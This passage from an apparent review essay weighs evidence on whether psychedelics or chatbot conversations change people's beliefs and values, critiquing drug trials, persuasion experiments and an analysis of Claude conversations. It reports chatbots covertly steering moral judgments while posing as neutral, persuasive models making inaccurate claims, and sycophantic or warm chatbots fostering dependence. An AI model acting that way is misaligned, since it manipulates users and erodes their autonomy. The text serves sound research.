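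On a second test, which used cues to prompt mental images, the p-value was 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers inferred that a suggestion must be fairly long and detailed for LSD to strengthen it. But with only ten people, one result may have fallen below the threshold and the other above it more by chance than because of any real difference between the tests.

*LSD, madness and healing* (Wießner, Falchi and colleagues, 2021) used the same scale with 24 healthy volunteers in Brazil. Each took 50 micrograms of LSD on one occasion and an inactive placebo on another, in random order, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers were supposed to know which was which. LSD again raised suggestibility. The increase did not correlate with any of the drug's other measured effects, including mystical experience and the feeling of losing one's self. So the lawyer's overwhelming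 experience at the retreat would not show that she was unusually suggestible at the time. LSD also increased "aberrant salience", the sense that ordinary things carry special significance, and this increase did correlate with mystical experience and loss of self. Aberrant salience may have more to do with the false insights discussed earlier than suggestibility does.

Both experiments support the claim that LSD makes people more suggestible, but only in the narrow sense that the scale measures. A volunteer who vividly tastes an imaginary orange has agreed to imagine it and can stop, and she doesn't believe that she is eating one. Someone who accepts that plants have minds, or that her career matters less than she thought, takes on a belief that she must still hold when the drug has worn off and nobody is prompting her. High scorers might also accept such beliefs more readily, but the scale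 doesn't measure that.

Duerler and colleagues came closer to testing opinion. In a brain scanner, 24 volunteers rated the aesthetic quality of pictures, saw how a group had supposedly rated each one, and then rated it again. Each volunteer did this three times: after a placebo, after 100 micrograms of LSD, and after LSD preceded by ketanserin, a drug that blocks the 5-HT2A receptor. When the group's rating was already close to their own, volunteers moved their second rating further toward it on LSD than on placebo (p = 0.01). When the group disagreed strongly, LSD made no significant difference.

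The simplest Bayesian account does not easily explain this result. In the earlier equation, the share of the gap that a person closes depends only on the two precisions, so the lawyer moves a fifth of the way whether the testimony is 0.2 or 1. If LSD simply loosened priors, volunteers should also have moved further toward opinions unlike their own. Duerler and colleagues suggest that people on LSD find similar opinions more relevant to themselves and care less about the social consequences of differing from a group. Many small steps toward similar opinions could in principle take someone far from their original views, but the volunteers took only one step per picture, and changing a rating did not commit them to anything.

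Ketanserin eliminated LSD's effect on the brain's response to the group's ratings. The behavioural evidence is weaker, because volunteers did not adapt significantly more on LSD alone than on LSD with ketanserin.

A person's usual suggestibility may also affect how well psychedelic treatment works. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* describes a trial that compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Among patients who took psilocybin, those who were more suggestible beforehand improved more, by about 3.5 points on a standard depression scale for each standard deviation of suggestibility. There was no such link among patients who took escitalopram. This finding concerns symptoms, so it doesn't show whether patients adopted any of their therapists' beliefs.

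*Do psychedelics change beliefs?* argues that psychedelics may change how much emotion and other people's suggestions affect what people believe, rather than create new beliefs directly. If so, people who take the same drug in different company should form different beliefs.

### Beliefs weeks and months later

The most dramatic figures come from a Johns Hopkins survey of 2,374 people about a psychedelic experience they had had, on average, 8.4 years earlier. They rated their current beliefs and, from memory, their beliefs about a month before and a month after the experience. The share who called themselves believers in God, a higher power or an ultimate reality rose from 29 to 59 percent. Agreement with paranormal and spiritual claims rose by 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, and the increase had not faded by the time of the survey.

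*A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) analysed the first 1,606 of these responses. Agreement that plants can have conscious experience rose from 26 to 61 percent, and agreement that the universe is conscious rose from 34 to 80 percent. Superstitions about black cats and broken mirrors hardly changed, so respondents weren't just agreeing with everything strange. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes*, the lead investigator, Sandeep Nayak, said that researchers had "undertheorized and underemphasized" such changes.

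However, the researchers had advertised for people whose beliefs had changed after taking a psychedelic. If 5 percent of users change their beliefs and only those users answer the advertisement, everyone who responds will report a change. We can therefore use the survey to learn what such changes are like, but not how often they happen.

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* surveyed people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony, rather than relying on memory. The survey had 866 respondents, but the comparisons over time included only 122 of them. On a nine-item scale, their shift away from the view that reality is entirely physical had a small to moderate effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, the effect size was 0.73 at six months. Belief in fate also strengthened at four weeks, but across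 the whole group this had faded by six months.

The shift was larger in people who had felt emotionally in step with others at the ceremony, and this link depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. This fits the idea that the other people present influence the shift. Given this pattern, and without a comparison group of people who attended a ceremony but took no psychedelic, it is hard to attribute the shift to the drug alone.

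The same paper reports on the psilocybin and escitalopram trial, which did have a comparison group. After six weeks, the 30 patients on psilocybin had moved away from physicalism, with an effect size of 0.45. The shift among the 29 on escitalopram had an effect size of 0.2 and was not significant. The researchers compared the groups using a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and report p = 0.041. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

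Nayak later led a larger study, *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024), that asked people about their beliefs before they took psilocybin. It recruited people who already planned to take the drug outside a laboratory, and its advertisement didn't mention beliefs. Of the 657 participants who remained two to three months after the experience, 46.1 percent had been believers at the start and 46.6 percent were at the end. Belief in materialism, idealism (the view that everything derives from mind) and dualism (the view that mind and matter are separate) did not change significantly. Belief in determinism rose slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

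People did become more willing to attribute consciousness to other things. Among the 255 who answered these questions every time, the largest rise was for insects, at 0.35 standard deviations after two to three months. Ratings for plants rose from 0.64 to 0.95 on a scale from −3 to +3. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly, or from reading about mushrooms and consciousness in the meantime.

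Nayak and colleagues also found a sign that memory had distorted the earlier survey. Their participants' ratings of consciousness *before* taking psilocybin were close to the earlier respondents' ratings for *after* their psychedelic experience. Those respondents may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been, or they may really have started out more sceptical, which left them more room to change.

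There are several possible reasons why the ceremony study found a shift and the larger study found almost none:

- Nearly half of the 122 people in the ceremony study were new to psychedelics, compared with about one in seven in the larger study. Experienced users may have changed their beliefs years earlier. In an exploratory analysis, first-time users in the larger study did become less materialist, by 0.27 standard deviations, but they did not become more religious.
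- Only 2 to 4 percent of participants in the larger study took the drug in a ceremony. Nayak and colleagues found no sign that ceremonies made a difference, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one.
- The larger study used one question for each philosophical view, and a single question is a less reliable measure than a nine-item scale.
- The effect sizes are not quite comparable. The ceremony study divided the average change by how much individual changes varied, whereas Nayak and colleagues used the spread of people's scores. On their scale, the ceremony effects would probably look smaller.

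Some participants may have changed even though the average change was zero, and Nayak and colleagues warn that large changes remain possible in settings that encourage them. But they conclude that concern about psychedelics changing people's religious and metaphysical beliefs may have been "inflated".

In *Therapeutic benefit versus epistemic risk*, Borkel, Rojas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) propose that psychedelics can also alter "epistemic criteria", the standards by which a person justifies beliefs. Someone who used to rely on evidence might start giving more authority to revelation, and might not notice the change. Like the epistemic drift that Pollak and colleagues describe, this could affect many later beliefs. In the retrospective Johns Hopkins survey, agreement that science is the most effective way to understand the universe fell from 68 to 44 percent. That result fits the proposal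 but has all the survey's weaknesses, and Borkel and colleagues say their hypothesis still needs testing.

### Values

*Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) reviewed studies of value change and sorted the results using Schwartz's scheme. Most changes were toward self-transcendence. People reported more concern for others, a closer relationship with nature and less interest in financial success. Some studies found greater altruism 14 months after the experience, and one found a closer relationship with nature after two years. Kähönen explains these changes using the philosopher Iris Murdoch's term "unselfing", meaning that when people are less preoccupied with themselves, they notice other things worth caring about.

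The review combines surveys of lifetime drug use, interviews and experiments, and most of the original researchers did not set out to measure Schwartz's values. No one seems to have given people Schwartz's own questionnaire before and after they took a psychedelic, so it is hard to know whether people ranked their values differently afterwards or just became more enthusiastic about several good things at once. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* describes findings on moral reasoning and prosocial behaviour as "strongly mixed".

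The best experimental evidence comes from a double-blind trial with 89 healthy volunteers, analysed in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026). Thirty took 10 mg of psilocybin, 30 took 25 mg and 29 took a placebo. After 8 days and again after 85, they completed the Life Changes Inventory, a 50-item questionnaire originally designed for people who had near-death experiences. Respondents rate how much various values and attitudes have changed, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased).

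At day 85, the overall score was 0.10 in the placebo group, 0.49 in the 10 mg group and 0.47 in the 25 mg group. Concern for others had risen more than with placebo, by 0.38 points at 10 mg and 0.51 at 25 mg. Concern with worldly achievement had fallen relative to placebo, by 0.25 points at 10 mg and 0.10 at 25 mg, though only the 10 mg difference was significant. The lawyer at the retreat changed in the same direction, and in the trial the pattern had lasted nearly three months.

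But the volunteers did not rate their values before the trial. They judged their own change afterwards, so the inventory measures how much they believed they had changed. Its questions were about change since "the psilocybin experience", and anyone who had realised that her capsules contained only starch had little reason to report much. The volunteers did complete a standard personality questionnaire both before and after, and on that the psilocybin groups did not differ from placebo. Volunteers also reported about as much change after the lower dose (10 mg) as after the higher one. Perhaps the lower dose is enough for the full effect, or perhaps people report change whenever they can tell that they have had a psychedelic.

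People may also start acting on values they already held. The lawyer might say that she had always valued her family most and had finally begun to live that way. *Psychological flexibility as a mechanism of change in psilocybin-assisted therapy* measured this in patients with depression. Two weeks after psilocybin, they scored higher on living in line with their values than at the start of the trial, and the improvement lasted to week 16. However, their two-week scores were not significantly higher than after placebo. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that patients acted more on their existing priorities, not that they had acquired new ones.

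Political attitudes offer another test, since views about obedience and tradition overlap with two of Schwartz's ten values, conformity and tradition. A small 2018 study without a randomized control group had found that patients with depression became less authoritarian after psilocybin. Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, looked for the effect in three further groups. They used five statements, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority", and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. None of the groups changed significantly:

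- Among people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, the average went from 1.87 to 1.79 after two weeks (269 people) and was the same after four (180 people).
- In 28 healthy volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic, it was 2.09 before a 25 mg dose of psilocybin and 1.96 four weeks later.
- In the psilocybin and escitalopram trial, it fell by 0.03 points with psilocybin and 0.06 with escitalopram.

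Simonsson and colleagues point out that their participants were not very authoritarian to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. Some patients could also have become more authoritarian and others less, so that the changes cancelled out in the average. If so, individual changes should have varied more on psilocybin than on escitalopram. They varied slightly more (standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.37), but chance could easily produce that difference in groups of about 30.

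| Study | People compared | Comparison group | Main result | Time since the drug or start of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective Johns Hopkins survey | 2,374 | None | Believers rose from 29% to 59%, from memory | 8.4 years on average |
| *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, ceremonies | 122 | None | Shift away from physicalism, effect size 0.46 | 6 months |
| *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, depression trial | 59 | Escitalopram | Effect size 0.45, against 0.2 with escitalopram | 6 weeks |
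| Nayak and colleagues | 255 to 657, depending on the question | None | Believers 46.1% before, 46.6% after; more consciousness attributed to animals and plants | 2 to 3 months |
| Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues | 89 | Placebo | Self-reported life change 0.37 to 0.39 points above placebo | 85 days |
| Simonsson and colleagues, depression trial | 59 | Escitalopram | No significant change in authoritarian attitudes | 6 weeks |

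### Why the cause is hard to isolate

People who sign up for a psychedelic ceremony differ from those who don't, and they may already be moving toward a more spiritual outlook. If so, some would have changed without the drug. A questionnaire before the ceremony records their outlook at that point but doesn't show whether it was already changing. Many participants also drop out of the studies. Nayak and colleagues began with 7,989 people and had follow-up answers from 8 percent of them. Those who kept replying may have been unusually changed or unusually conscientious.

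Random assignment deals with self-selection, because chance decides who gets the drug. But *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* notes that the obvious effects of psychedelics usually reveal who got the drug, a problem known as functional unblinding. Volunteers who have heard that psychedelics make people kinder or more spiritual may then look for these changes in themselves and find them.

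How much this matters is uncertain. In the psilocybin and escitalopram trial, patients expected about twice as much improvement from psilocybin as from escitalopram, but those who expected more from psilocybin did not improve more on it. So guessing correctly need not produce the expected result. This evidence concerns depression, though, and people's expectations about their own values may work differently. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* acknowledges that its researchers did not record participants' interest in metaphysics or the views of the people around them. The shift they found could therefore have come from the drug, from the people around the participants, or from the drug making those people more persuasive.

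### Reported change and established change

Deep value change after psychedelics is widely reported but not yet established. The placebo-controlled evidence for it consists mainly of people's own judgments, made within three months, that they have changed. These reports deserve some weight, especially since they agree on the direction of change, but people can sincerely misjudge how much their priorities have changed. There is better evidence that psychedelics make people more suggestible in the short term, though it comes from small experiments with LSD, none of which tracked whether suggestions had lasting effects.

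A stronger test would measure participants' values before the drug and a year later, and compare a full dose with a weaker one that still has noticeable effects. Researchers would also ask friends or relatives whether the participants had changed, and record participants' decisions about money, work and time.

The average effects of psychedelics found so far are modest, and some are close to zero, though individual lives may change as much as the lawyer's did. Psychedelics therefore do not provide a proven case of deep value change against which to measure conversation with chatbots. If experiments with chatbots also find small average effects, that alone would not set chatbots apart from psychedelics.

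## Randomised experiments on conversations with chatbots

Controlled experiments are easier to run on chatbots than on psychedelics, because people typing to a chatbot usually can't tell what instructions an experimenter has given it. Researchers can therefore compare conversations that feel much the same to participants. They have found that a few minutes of conversation can change a person's moral judgement or political opinion, and can briefly change which values they put first. The longest studies ran for about four weeks, so none tested months of influence, and the trials of that length focused on loneliness, attachment and attitudes to AI rather than values.

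### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scenario again. The chatbot discussed the act for four scenarios and something harmless for the other four, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios once more.

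When the chatbot discussed an act, it followed hidden instructions. If the participant's first rating was above 5, it tried to lower it by bringing up points such as good motives or pressure on the person involved. If the rating was below 5, it tried to raise it by pointing to foreseeable harm or neglected alternatives. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The instructions also required it to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing.

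| Scenarios | People | First rating | Right after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Not discussed | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The group for strictness is smaller because the chatbot had no occasion to argue for strictness with 21 of the people who returned. The further movement after the first day was not statistically significant in either direction, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

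A bigger problem is that the participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. Suppose someone's settled view of a scenario is a 5, but she answers 4 on some days and 6 on others. If she says 6, the chatbot tries to bring her down, and if she says 4, it tries to bring her up. Either way, regression to the mean will probably bring her next answer closer to 5, even if the chatbot has no effect. The flat average for the undiscussed scenarios doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that drift down cancel out low ratings that drift up.

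The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. For discussed scenarios, it counts any movement toward the chatbot's goal as positive, so regression to the mean from either side adds to the score. For undiscussed scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression largely cancels out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this in a supplementary analysis. They split the undiscussed scenarios into those that started above 5 and those that started below, then compared each set with its discussed counterpart. Right after the conversations, only the discussed scenarios had moved. The difference was significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and narrowly significant for leniency (p = 0.045), so the immediate effect is probably real.

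The two-week result is less secure. By then, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios that had started high had also fallen significantly, while ratings of the discussed ones had not changed since the conversation. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But because the undiscussed ratings also fell, some of the drop from 7.48 to 6.81 would probably have happened without any persuasion. The paper does not report the comparison that would settle this, between the total two-week change in discussed scenarios and in undiscussed ones with equally high first ratings. Randomly choosing which direction the chatbot argued in, whatever the first rating, would have avoided the problem.

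Even taken at face value, these results show only changed judgments of particular acts. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, although Teng and colleagues reasonably reply that blame and punishment are separate judgments. Ratings of acts that were not discussed did not change immediately either, as they might have if participants had adopted a generally stricter or more lenient standard. This is weak evidence against a deeper change, though, because the chatbot often pushed the same person toward leniency on one act and strictness on another. Nobody asked participants whether they approved of the changes in their judgments, which for some participants went in opposite directions.

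Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because they found the persuasive and the chatty bot about equally likeable and convincing. This inference also needs care, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the manager.

### A chatbot told to stay neutral

In a study closer to ordinary use, Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma set personal ambitions against obligations to others. In one, someone had to choose between a more senior job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. In another, a young carer planned to move out while the family's finances were getting worse.

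Every participant advised on three dilemmas in a session of about half an hour. After each one, they filled in part of Schwartz's values questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to described people with different goals. The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, 150 people talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by AI, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

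Rahman and colleagues calculated how much more weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as security and concern for others. Compared with people who read the fixed text, this score rose on a six-point scale by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects are moderate, at 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations. After the next dilemma, the differences shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08 and were no longer significant.

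Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about others. Both lawyers moved in the opposite direction, which is also the direction people most often report after psychedelics. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on a bias toward individual achievement that other researchers have found in AI output, but their experiment did not test this.

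It also can't show which part of the conversation mattered. Talking to the chatbot took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so participants had more time to think. The chatbot could also have raised new considerations, which the fixed text did not. How favourably participants rated the chatbot did not predict how far their views moved.

### Why one change lasted and the other faded

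The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that Teng's chatbot was trying to persuade and Rahman's was not. A persuasive conversation gives the participant a conclusion to remember, while a neutral one may only bring certain considerations to mind, which stop influencing her once she turns to something else.

The studies also differed in that Teng and colleagues recorded verdicts, while Rahman and colleagues recorded value priorities. A person can keep a verdict for as long as she remembers her reasons for it. Like the lawyer who refused the promotion after reading the contract, Teng's participants may have changed their verdicts after noticing a new fact, such as one that partly excused the manager, without caring any less about fairness.

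Timing alone can't explain the difference, because the effect in Teng and colleagues' study was still present after two weeks, while the one in Rahman and colleagues' study faded within the session. What participants were thinking about at the final measurement may matter more. Teng and colleagues asked again about the same eight acts, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked about values just after participants had moved on to a new dilemma. Some of the shift might have come back if Rahman and colleagues had returned to the dilemma participants had discussed with the chatbot. Teng and colleagues might have found no effect at follow-up if they had used new scenarios.

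On this reading, a chatbot can leave a person with a lasting answer to one question while her general priorities return to where they were, which would be nearly the opposite of deep value change. This reading is only plausible, because the two-week result may partly be regression. An experiment could test it by giving some people a persuasive chatbot and others a neutral one, choosing the direction of persuasion at random, and measuring both verdicts and values weeks later on old and new dilemmas.

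Changes in value priorities can outlast a session. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's values without AI, with small to medium effects. The methods included asking people to examine their reasons for holding a value, making them dissatisfied with their own ranking, and reminding them of death. The most durable intervention, a half-hour exercise that still had an effect after four weeks, aimed to make people care more about others and had them do much of the convincing themselves. The neutral chatbots produced an immediate shift of roughly the same size as these interventions without naming any values, but nobody has shown that a brief conversation with a chatbot can have an effect that lasts as long as the exercise's did.

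### Facts, reasons and recommendations

The best case that chatbots influence people through evidence comes from work on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that participants' belief in the theory fell by 20 percent on average and had not changed significantly from that level two months later.

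*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a follow-up by Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues with 955 people. Participants described a conspiracy theory or another doubtful idea they believed, and discussed it with GPT-4o in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and gave the chatbot a more human tone in half the conversations. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and confidence in the other ideas by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a measurable difference.

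Morrin and colleagues propose that a chatbot's persona and warmth change how much weight people give to its testimony. In this experiment, changing the manner of the replies while keeping the arguments the same had no detectable effect. Two rounds of debate about a factual claim may be too short and too adversarial for warmth to matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that it does. Boissin credits the quality of the arguments. That is probably right, but the experiment did not vary their quality, so it shows only that the label and tone made no detectable difference.

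In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, usually for around nine minutes. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained after a month.

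The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than this general instruction to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. This suggests that people were responding to what looked like information, but it does not mean that evidence produced 44 percent of any one person's change of mind.

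Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims across the whole study as accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more convincing. Accuracy probably fell because a model producing 20 or more factual claims in a few minutes runs out of true ones.

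A person who changes her mind because of a false statistic has still responded to a reason, though a bad one. She can check the number, or a friend can correct it, and her opinion may then change back. A false insight from a drug often includes nothing she could check. In practice the difference may be smaller, because few people will check 20 claims.

### Moral advice

Landes and colleagues studied moral questions, where there is often no fact to check. In one of their dilemmas, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. In their first experiment, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous choice in six such dilemmas. The advice moved them by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher made no difference, even though people rated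 the philosopher as more trustworthy.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot a few questions of their own. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose colleagues weren't doing their share. When the chatbot then gave advice on the laptop or on the sale of a used car, it was about as persuasive to people who had received absurd answers as to those who had received sensible ones.

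The third experiment, with 663 people, suggests that these results can't be explained by people ignoring the speaker and judging the reasons. Everyone received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also got reasonable arguments for it, a second got only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third got ridiculous arguments, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated. The reasonable arguments were no more persuasive than the recommendation with a restatement, which moved people about 7 points toward the selfish choice. The ridiculous arguments moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice whenever it seems good enough, and examine it more closely only when something is obviously wrong.

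That conclusion may be too strong. The "good" reasons came from the selfish advice in the first experiment, which readers had rated 39 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79 for the generous advice. People may have found those reasons weak, which would explain why they added little, and better arguments might have made a difference. The restatement also reminded people of the higher price, which is the main reason for selling online. Still, Landes and colleagues note that a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, on a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save others, also found that a justification added nothing to a recommendation. In an earlier study of such dilemmas, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and readers' judgments tended to follow whichever advice they saw.

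How much chatbots influence people through evidence appears to depend on the subject. Facts or apparent facts account for much of the influence on views about conspiracy theories and policy, while a recommendation can be enough to sway people on moral dilemmas. Deep value change is closer to the moral case, which is a reason for concern, but the experiments on moral advice cover single decisions and mostly measure them within minutes.

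Teng's chatbot shows why the two kinds of influence are hard to separate. It gave real reasons, since a manager's motives may well bear on how badly he behaved. But it chose them according to the participant's first rating, not the merits of the question. If she had started at 4 instead of 6, it would have argued the other side. The truthful but sycophantic bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations also selected its reasons, but to agree with the user rather than to change her view.

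Writing assistants provide a cleaner test. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about a public debate with help from an AI that favoured one side, and afterwards reported attitudes that leaned towards that side. In further research on such assistants, most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text, so better arguments can't explain the difference. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. If the lawyer with the chatbot accepted a suggested phrase about her family in a letter, she could be persuading herself in this way without any argument from the AI.

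### Trials lasting days or weeks

A few trials have followed people through repeated conversations. In the shortest, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants, the chatbot drew on summaries of earlier sessions or on a survey about their lives. Personalisation affected what people disclosed and how they received advice, but perceptions of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so some of these trends over time could come from answering the same questions every day.

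In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with neutral chatbots, sycophantic ones moved people 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. Users of sycophantic chatbots were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

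Their thinking changed less than the theory of delusional spirals might suggest. They were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot, and their intellectual humility was almost identical. However, the chatbots kept no memory between sessions and the conversations covered various topics, so repetition had little chance to strengthen any single belief. The trial shows that three weeks of agreement can change whom people want to talk to, but it provides less evidence about what they would come to believe if they returned to one subject every evening.

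*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like a drug trial. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how much its replies encouraged a relationship with the user, in five doses from cold and formal to very warm. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

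People liked moderately warm versions best, and the warmest put some of them off. Warm versions initially scored 11 points higher than cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth conversation. Yet people who used warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which a person keeps wanting something while enjoying it less. They found no benefit to psychological or social health.

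Four weeks of use also shifted participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Psychedelics appear to affect which things people think have minds too, but the resemblance may be superficial. Someone who talks daily to a chatbot that claims to have feelings has received testimony, however unreliable, about whether it is conscious, while someone who attributes more consciousness to insects after taking psilocybin has received no such testimony.

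Other trials provide little evidence about beliefs or values. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared text with voice, and different conversation topics, over four weeks. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people in that trial who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The differences were small, and participants were not randomly assigned how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse.

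| Study | Time with the chatbot | Main outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | Value priorities | Next task, same session |
| Teng and colleagues | 20 minutes on moral scenarios | Verdicts on the same scenarios | 2 weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 9 minutes | Political opinions | 1 month |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 75 to 100 minutes over 5 days | Views of AI, disclosure, advice-seeking | Day 5 |
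| Ibrahim and colleagues | About 10 conversations over 3 weeks | Advice-seeking, social satisfaction | 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | 100 to 200 minutes over 4 weeks | Attachment, well-being, beliefs about AI | About 4 weeks |

If the lawyer talked to her chatbot for half an hour on 200 evenings, she spent 100 hours with it, at least 30 times as much as anyone was asked to spend in Kirk's trial. Short experiments can't rule out that small effects build up over that time. Suppose each conversation shifts her priorities by 0.4 points, as in Rahman's study, and 95 percent of the shift is gone by the next day. The remaining 0.02 points would be far too small to detect with 50 people in each group. After 30 such evenings, though, the lasting change would add up to 0.6 points, more than the temporary shift from one conversation.

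That sum assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction and that the effect never wears off. Kirk's results are mixed on the second assumption. The appeal of a warm chatbot faded with use, but reliance on chatbots for emotional conversations grew. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points.

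## Chat records and case reports from real AI use

In the experiments, researchers chose the chatbot and usually the topic. Records of real use show what people talk about when they choose for themselves, including long, intense exchanges that would be unethical to set up on purpose. But these people weren't randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot, so it is much harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

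### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product. To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. One model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest.

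The ratings covered three ways a conversation can lead someone astray: she may come to believe something false, make a value judgment that doesn't reflect her own values, or act against those values. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean general principles of the kind Schwartz describes. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

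A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the main ratings grade the *potential* for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion, and the potential for distorted value judgments is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the chatbot.

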